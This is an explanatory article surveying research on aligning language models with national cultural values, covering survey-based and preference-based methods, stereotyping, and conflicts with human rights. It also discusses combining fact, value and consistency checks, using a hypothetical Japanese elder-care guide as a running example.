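Survey data is scarce for many cultures, so Xu, Leng and colleagues had a model produce its own. Their method, CultureSPA, appeared in *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024):

1. Starting from 260 survey questions, Llama-3-8B writes about 12,800 new ones.
2. It answers each question without a country, then again as a person from each of 18 countries.
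3. A program keeps the answers that changed when the prompt named a country, about 27% of the total.
4. The researchers fine-tune the model on these 62,127 answers, each with its country in the prompt.

The third step matters most. When Xu and colleagues instead trained the model on answers that stayed the same for every country, its values moved closer to those of countries such as Canada and Britain but further from those of countries in Asia and Africa. Such answers probably reflect the model's default values.

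The score rose only slightly, from 66.2 to 67.3, on a scale where 100 means complete agreement with each country's most common answers. It reached 69.1 with a more elaborate prompt that included real survey answers as examples. Accuracy in mathematics fell by 1.4 points.

CultureSPA adds no outside evidence to the training data, so it can make the model's existing knowledge easier to use but can't correct it. If the model has learned something false about Nigerian opinion, its answers will still change when the prompt names Nigeria, and CultureSPA will keep those answers for training.

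### Rewarding a country's preferences

The methods so far use survey answers. A reward model can instead learn from people's choices between two replies, and then supply the reward in KL-penalised training. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) uses PRISM, a set of conversations in which people from many countries rated replies on controversial subjects. The paper trains separate reward models for Australia, Canada, Chile, Israel, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa.

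Most people prefer a clear reply to a confusing one wherever they live, so many of the choices say little about a country. To find those that do, the method uses a general reward model, trained on broad preference data, which gives scores r₊ to the reply the person preferred and r₋ to the other. It keeps a pair only if

exp(r₊) / (exp(r₊) + exp(r₋)) < τ

With τ = 0.5, these are the pairs on which the general model disagrees with the person. Each pair then gets a weight:

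w = min(exp((r₊ − r₋)/β), 1)

With β = 1, a pair whose preferred reply scores 0.5 lower gets a weight of 0.61, and one whose preferred reply scores 3 lower gets 0.05. Strong disagreements therefore get little weight, because Oh and colleagues reason that they are more likely to be errors or extreme views.

Ordinary fine-tuning of a small reward model on a country's data raised the share of choices it predicted correctly from 58.6% to 62.1%. The new method reached 63.4% with about half of the data or slightly more, and picking the same number of pairs at random worked less well. With a larger reward model, the best version gained only 0.2 points over ordinary fine-tuning, and filtering lowered the score.

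The method had even less effect on distinctive preferences. On the pairs where people disagreed with the general model, the small model's choice matched theirs 28.7% of the time, compared with 27.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. Oh and colleagues regard a very high score on this measure as a possible sign of bias. But the weights suppress views that a community holds firmly and the general model rejects, because they cannot distinguish those views from errors.

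The conversations are in English, which leaves out most people in Chile and Mexico, and some countries had only a few dozen participants. The training also treats each country as one group.

Another difficulty is that people choose replies for many reasons. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) examined the comments that PRISM's participants wrote about their choices in conversations about values or controversies. Only 11.4% mentioned agreement with their values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. A reward model trained on these choices will learn much more about what people find useful than what they believe.

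### Stereotypes and hidden minorities

Critics object that conditioning a model on a country makes it reproduce a stereotype of the people there. *From Anger to Joy* (2025) gives an example in which a small Llama model, answering as an Indian, predicted heated discussions because of cultural and family expectations. A user who doesn't fit the stereotype may get worse advice than if the model had not been given her nationality.

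Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, measured how much models exaggerate or understate national differences. Suppose 80% of people in one country agree with a statement and 40% in another. A model that gives 100% and 0% exaggerates the difference, while one that gives 62% and 58% understates it. The researchers calculated how far each country's answers were from the average of all countries, both for the model and for people, then divided the model's figure by the human one. A ratio of 100% means the differences are the right size overall.

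Four open models were tested on a values survey and a personality test. When the prompt gave only a country, the ratio was between 184% and 501%. When it also gave a detailed invented biography, the ratio fell to between 14% and 59%. The biographies caused part of this flattening because their traits, such as beliefs and lifestyle, came from the same list for every country.

One reply to the objection is to match the whole distribution of answers instead of the average. This protects minorities better, but the usual scores don't reliably show whether it has worked. In Chae and colleagues' tests, the detailed biographies usually had the best distribution scores even though they flattened differences between countries the most. The models' other errors were so large that erasing every difference between countries in the human survey data would have produced an error only 9% as large as the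 typical model's. The ratio isn't enough on its own either, because it stays the same if two countries swap answers. A developer needs both measures, plus a check that the countries come in the right order.

Another reply is to use smaller groups. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) replaces the single national character with four, representing younger, middle-aged and older people and the population as a whole. However, age groups don't represent religious or regional minorities, and finer categories can become stereotypes. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026) found that models matched the values of dominant groups better than those of others. It also warns that someone could use accurate imitations of a community to fake its support for a cause.

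### Asking members of the community

The most direct approach is to ask people themselves. Yao and colleagues recruited more than 700 participants in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to build a dataset called Re³Culture. Participants chose situations they considered realistic, important and distinctive for their culture. They then ranked the values that should guide a reply, wrote the reply and listed what it should avoid.

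On a standard values questionnaire, the average gap between demographic groups within a culture (0.306) was almost as large as the average gap between cultures (0.354). Models playing members of these cultures varied less than the real groups did. The models matched people under 45 better than older people, and in Singapore they matched the three largest ethnic groups better than smaller ones such as Eurasians.

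Participants' general answers to the questionnaire also predicted which of two values they would rank higher in a given situation only about 53% of the time, barely better than chance. People ranked conformity above self-direction in questions of law and justice, but self-direction far ahead in choices about their own lives. Steering a model toward a fixed point on a map cannot reproduce this variation between situations.

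Participants answered once for themselves and once according to what they thought their community expected, and the two sets of answers differed. Models' imitations were usually closer to the perceived expectations than to people's own values. Suppose most people in a town accept divorce, but each believes the neighbours condemn it. A model trained on perceived expectations would advise against divorce as if most of the town opposed it.

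A participant's ranking of values is more informative than a choice between two replies, but it only modestly narrows down what a good reply looks like. A judge found that 95.3% of the written replies were consistent with the participant's ranking. When the researchers swapped the top two values in the ranking, the judge still found 84.5% consistent.

### Who sets the target

In most of these studies, the researchers chose the country, the questions and the way to combine the answers. A company or a government could make the same choices for millions of users. How much weight a model should give a population's average answer depends on the task. Someone simulating an opinion poll needs the distribution of the population's answers. A user in Amman who is thinking of leaving her husband may want to know what people around her will think, but her own values should guide the advice.

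Some target values conflict with human rights. One of the ten map questions is whether homosexuality is justifiable, so moving a model toward survival values includes making it less accepting of gay people. Given a dilemma about a gay employee, a model that matches the national average may recommend discrimination.

*Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) tested language models with survey questions. Eren and colleagues summarise the result: models less aligned with WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) populations gave more culturally varied answers but were more likely to contradict human rights principles.

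The language of a prompt can affect how a model treats rights, even when nobody is steering the model toward a particular culture. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, and translated them into seven other languages. Eleven models responded, and a judge rated their support for the restriction from 1 to 5. Most models supported restrictions more in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5 was the extreme case, scoring 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi.

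Given these figures, a developer who translates a product should retest its responses on rights in each language. The figures are not evidence of what Hindi speakers believe, because the only human comparison involved four people and 20 scenarios. Samway and colleagues also shifted the ratings substantially by prompting models to defend either individual rights or government authority.

A developer can reduce the conflict by separating description from endorsement. A model can report accurately that most people in a country disapprove of homosexuality without advising an employer to act on it. For advice, the developer can first exclude replies that violate a fixed set of rights, then choose from the rest those that best match local values. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is an obvious starting point, but its rights can conflict, as free expression and privacy do. Someone has to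 decide which takes priority, and people can challenge that decision only if the developer publishes it.

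## Applying the three controls together

A developer may need text that is accurate, coherent and suited to a population's values. The three controls can interfere with one another, so the order in which the developer applies them matters.

In this hypothetical running example, a publisher wants a model to write a ten-page guide for people in Japan who are caring for an elderly parent. The guide has three kinds of sentences.

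| Kind of sentence | Constructed example | What to check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | "Residents aged 65 or over who need care can apply for long-term care insurance services." | Official sources |
| Value-laden advice | "Talk to your brothers and sisters before deciding who will look after your father." | Survey answers and readers in Japan |
| Reference to earlier text | "Take the form from page 2 to the same office." | The rest of the guide |

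Some sentences combine a factual claim with a value judgment, as in "Care homes are expensive, so a good daughter looks after her mother herself." The developer should split such a sentence before checking it, because a source can confirm or refute the claim about cost but not the view about duty.

### When deleting a claim breaks a reference

Suppose the guide says, "An assessor will come to your father's home. After the visit, the office will tell you his care level." If a filter deletes the first sentence as doubtful, "the visit" no longer refers to anything.

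In an example from *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, claim-by-claim filtering removed a step that calculated a slope in a second way but kept the next step, which set the two slopes equal. The paper's method keeps a claim only if the claims it depends on are also kept. On competition mathematics, 90% of the answers filtered this way were correct and coherent, and they retained close to 80% of the claims.

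Coherent fragments were also more useful to a model that had to complete them. The original answers had an error rate of 28%. With the strictest filter, completing the coherent fragments lowered the rate to 10%, while completing the fragments from claim-by-claim filtering lowered it only to 26%. With a slightly looser filter, the rates were 11% and 17%.

GPT-4o could map the dependencies between claims in mathematics, but its maps for biographies were nonsensical because most facts about a person's life do not follow from one another. In a care guide, the steps of an application depend on one another but fees and opening hours do not, so the developer needs to map only the steps and the references.

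### Staying consistent with an error

Suppose page 2 of the guide wrongly says that the insurance starts at age 70, and page 6 then says, "Your father is 67, so he will have to wait three years." As with a wrong entry in a story's record, a consistency check would pass page 6 because it agrees with page 2, and would reject a correction made only on page 6.

Researchers call it snowballing when a model builds on its own earlier mistake. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025), citing a 2023 study, explains that a false premise or repeated wrong answers in the text strengthen the model's association with further wrong answers.

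A newer test, in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured the effect claim by claim in Qwen3 models. After a supported claim, the next claim was unsupported 74% of the time in the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 29% of the time in the 8-billion-parameter model. After an unsupported claim, those rates were 1.08 and 1.71 times as high, or about 80% and 50%. The larger model was still more accurate in both situations, but an unsupported claim raised its risk of making another by about 21 percentage points, compared with six for the smaller model.

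Errors may also cluster because some subjects are harder than others. The paper reduced this problem by comparing claims within responses that contained both supported and unsupported ones. It also intervened, using a stronger model's probabilities to make some tokens less likely when the two models' predictions diverged sharply. In the best setting for each of six models, this cut the rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the response by 35% to 74%. The intervention is better evidence that early choices cause later errors, but not a very practical remedy, since a developer with access to the stronger model could have it write the text instead.

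Measuring a model's uncertainty is a poor way to find these later errors. The paper tested semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. Average semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for the later errors than for the initial error they followed. The later claims in a guide therefore need checking against sources even if the model shows little uncertainty about them.

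*HalluHard* (2026) found that, in conversations about research questions, GPT-5 repeated 16 of its 299 incorrect first-turn references in later turns (5%), while GPT-5.2 repeated 34 of 166 (20%). These counts don't prove snowballing, because a model might invent the same reference again in a fresh conversation. *MM-Snowball* (2026) studies snowballing in conversations about images, using questions that first presuppose a nonexistent object and then ask the model to reason about it.

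### When a cultural setting changes the facts

Few studies have measured whether conditioning a model on a culture changes its factual answers, and none of those described here tested a long document such as a care guide. The closest study, *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (Manev, 2026), questioned Gemma 3 12B in English but told it to answer from the perspective of German, Spanish or Bulgarian speakers. In eight of nine comparisons, its answers moved closer to the ones it gave in the language of those speakers.

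Manev wanted this shift, and many of the questions, such as the nationality of someone with two citizenships, had more than one defensible answer. The language of the question affected answers about people's occupations and cities of origin the most, and answers about capital cities the least. *Same question, different history* (2026) describes a similar effect in disputes about who invented a technology. For example, a model may mention the Brazilian aviation pioneer Alberto Santos-Dumont to a student who asks in Portuguese but not to one who asks in English.

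Personas can also raise or lower accuracy on questions with one correct answer. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) tested ten personas on questions about Igbo culture. Every persona raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, by 8.1 to 12.8 points, but a model with Africa-specific training lost five or six points from a baseline of 93.2%. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) found that every expert persona it tested lowered scores on the general exam MMLU. These personas were professional roles, so the result may not apply to national ones.

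Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, found that putting a user's self-description, such as "an aspiring shipbroker", before a factual question could change whether the answer was correct. A guide that adapts to each reader therefore needs fact checks with different reader profiles.

Stronger methods of setting values have mixed effects on knowledge. *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing* (2026) tested ten basic human values, such as security and tradition, instead of national cultures. The table gives average MMLU scores.

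| Method | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-13B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 65.7% | 49.2% | 72.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 63.0% | 47.2% | 70.2% |
| Activation steering | 65.0% | 49.9% | 65.7% |

Fine-tuning lowered all three models' scores by between two and three points, while steering hardly changed the Llama models' scores but lowered Qwen's by almost seven. Dang and colleagues' cultural steering also lowered general knowledge scores, but *YaPO* (2026) found that its own cultural steering hardly changed them.

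In *From Surveys to Narratives* (Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues, 2025), fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on survey answers lowered its MMLU score from 45.4 to an average of 42.8. Adding Wikipedia articles and examples of social norms to the training data raised the score to 52.6. Training on the norms alone gave a score of 19.6, so part of both changes may reflect how well the model followed the answer format, which makes the score a weak measure of lost knowledge.

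For the guide, these results are enough reason to write the facts without a persona and to recheck them after changing the advice.

### How often all three checks pass

Suppose the publisher tests many versions of the guide. The fact check passes 90% of them, the value check 80% and the consistency check 70%. If the results are independent, the share that passes all three is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504, or 50.4%

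If no guide fails more than one check, 10% + 20% + 30% = 60% of guides fail a check and 40% pass all three. If every guide that fails the fact or value check also fails the consistency check, 70% pass all three. Based on the separate rates alone, the share that passes all three could be anywhere from 40% to 70%, so the publisher has to count those guides directly.

The average of the separate rates, 80%, is too high in every case. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (Lorandi and Belz, 2026) criticises this kind of average in research on multi-attribute control, which aims to give a text several chosen properties at once. The study measured how often systems produced both the requested sentiment and the requested topic.

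| System | Sentiment | Topic | Average | Product | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 85.5% | 64.9% | 75.2% | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Plug and Play | 59.7% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 51.7% | 51.9% |
| Llama 2 70B, prompted | 87.6% | 55.7% | 71.6% | 48.8% | 48.4% |

The measured joint rates are close to the products of the separate rates, so successes on sentiment and topic were nearly independent. Accuracy and consistency are less likely to be independent, because one wrong fact can cause several later errors.

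Lorandi and Belz also found that published success rates are hard to compare. They re-tested several systems with three classifiers instead of one, and five of eight scores were lower than in the original papers. The largest fall was from 95.4% to 50.5%.

### Interference between controls

Asking for a second property can make a model worse at the first. Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, asked models for five levels of humour and had GPT-4.1 rank the results. When Llama-11B turned structured data into text, the rank correlation between the requested and judged levels fell from 0.73 to 0.31 once the prompt also specified a level of persuasiveness. For Qwen-14B it fell only from 0.90 to 0.84.

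Because of this kind of interference, success rates from separate tests cannot predict joint success. *Towards Lightweight, Adaptive and Attribute-Aware Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in separate tests on the benchmark it used, Qwen2-7B produced the requested sentiment 85.9% of the time and the requested topic 91.2% of the time. If both rates had held when a prompt requested both, at least 77.1% of texts would have met both requests, but only 62.4% did. Differences between the tests may explain part of the gap.

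Zhu and colleagues added several small sets of trainable weights, called LoRA modules, to the frozen model. A gate sets how much each module contributes, depending on the kind of property the prompt requests. Training also brings the internal states for sentiment and topic closer together, so that both can occur in one text, while keeping different sentiments apart. Joint success rose to 77.2%, but an ordinary LoRA module reached 73.6% on the same training data, so most of the gain came from the data. With Llama-3.1-70B, the ordinary module did slightly better than the new design.

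Training data can also cause interference. In *FAST* (2022), Chai, Pryzant and colleagues trained a model to write headlines with a control code for "short" or "long". Some kinds of article usually had long headlines, so the model based the length partly on the article instead of the code. It produced the requested length 89.6% of the time when the code matched the original headline's length, but only 64.1% when it did not. To correct this, they had the model write headlines of the opposite length to the originals, added the successful ones to the dataset and retrained the model. On a balanced test, accuracy rose from 78.0% to 82.5%.

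The care guide could have the same problem. If most Japanese text about ageing parents recommends family care, the model may recommend it whenever it writes about the subject, regardless of the value target. The publisher can test this by requesting a version with a very different value target and checking whether the advice changes.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A Lightweight Multi Aspect Controlled Text Generation Solution For Large Language Models*, addressed a similar problem in datasets that each label only one property. The sentiment examples were film reviews and the topic examples were news, so sentiment and topic rarely varied independently in the training data. They used GPT-3.5 to add the missing labels, make vague labels more specific and rewrite sentences from one dataset to fit the labels of another. They then fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-3B.

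| Training data | Sentiment | Topic | Toxicity | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.9% | 41.9% | 51.4% | 22.1% |
| Augmented | 77.8% | 71.1% | 82.8% | 47.6% |

Joint success more than doubled even though sentiment control fell by 21 points. Rewriting sentences helped most, since joint success was only 29.7% without it.

Handling requirements separately can also help. *Control Large Language Models via Divide and Conquer* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 included every required keyword 98% of the time when there were three keywords but only 13% when there were 15. The paper's method finds the missing keywords, generates text for those alone and merges the two texts. For recipes with 15 required ingredients, it raised Llama-2-7B's success rate from 5% to 98%. *C3TG* (2025) writes a draft with the requested properties, then revises it to resolve conflicts between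 those properties.

### Producing the guide

The publisher can apply the same principle by handling each kind of sentence in a separate stage. For example, the constructed draft says: "Long-term care insurance starts at 70. Your father is 67, so hire a carer yourself for the next three years."

1. **Fix the facts.** Without a national persona, the model compares each claim with official sources. It changes 70 to 65, then follows the dependencies and replaces the three-year wait with "he can apply now". The publisher locks the corrected facts.

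2. **Apply the value target to the advice.** The model receives survey results on family duty, including the spread of opinion, and may rewrite only the advice. "Hire a carer yourself" becomes "Ask your father what he wants, then talk with your brothers and sisters about how much care to share with professional services."

3. **Check consistency.** A judge compares the pages and follows every reference. It finds "once the three-year wait is over" on page 9, which now refers to nothing, and the model removes it.

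4. **Recheck the facts.** Rewritten advice can contain new claims. If the model has added "Your employer must give you a year's leave", the verifier has to check that sentence even though it appears among the advice. After any correction, the consistency check runs again.

The thresholds below are illustrative.

| Target | Measure | Threshold | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Share of claims that official sources support, with a person checking those about medicine, money and eligibility | 100% | Delete the claim, repair the sentences that depend on it and direct readers to the relevant office |
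| Values | Share of readers in Japan who find the advice acceptable, without knowing which version they have | 80% overall and 70% in every age group | Describe the options without recommending one |
| Consistency | Number of contradictions and broken references | Zero | Rewrite the passage from the locked facts, then send it to an editor if it fails again |
| All three together | Number of trial guides that meet every threshold above | 60 out of 60 | Have an editor review every guide before publication |

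Even if all 60 trial guides pass, the true failure rate could be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence.
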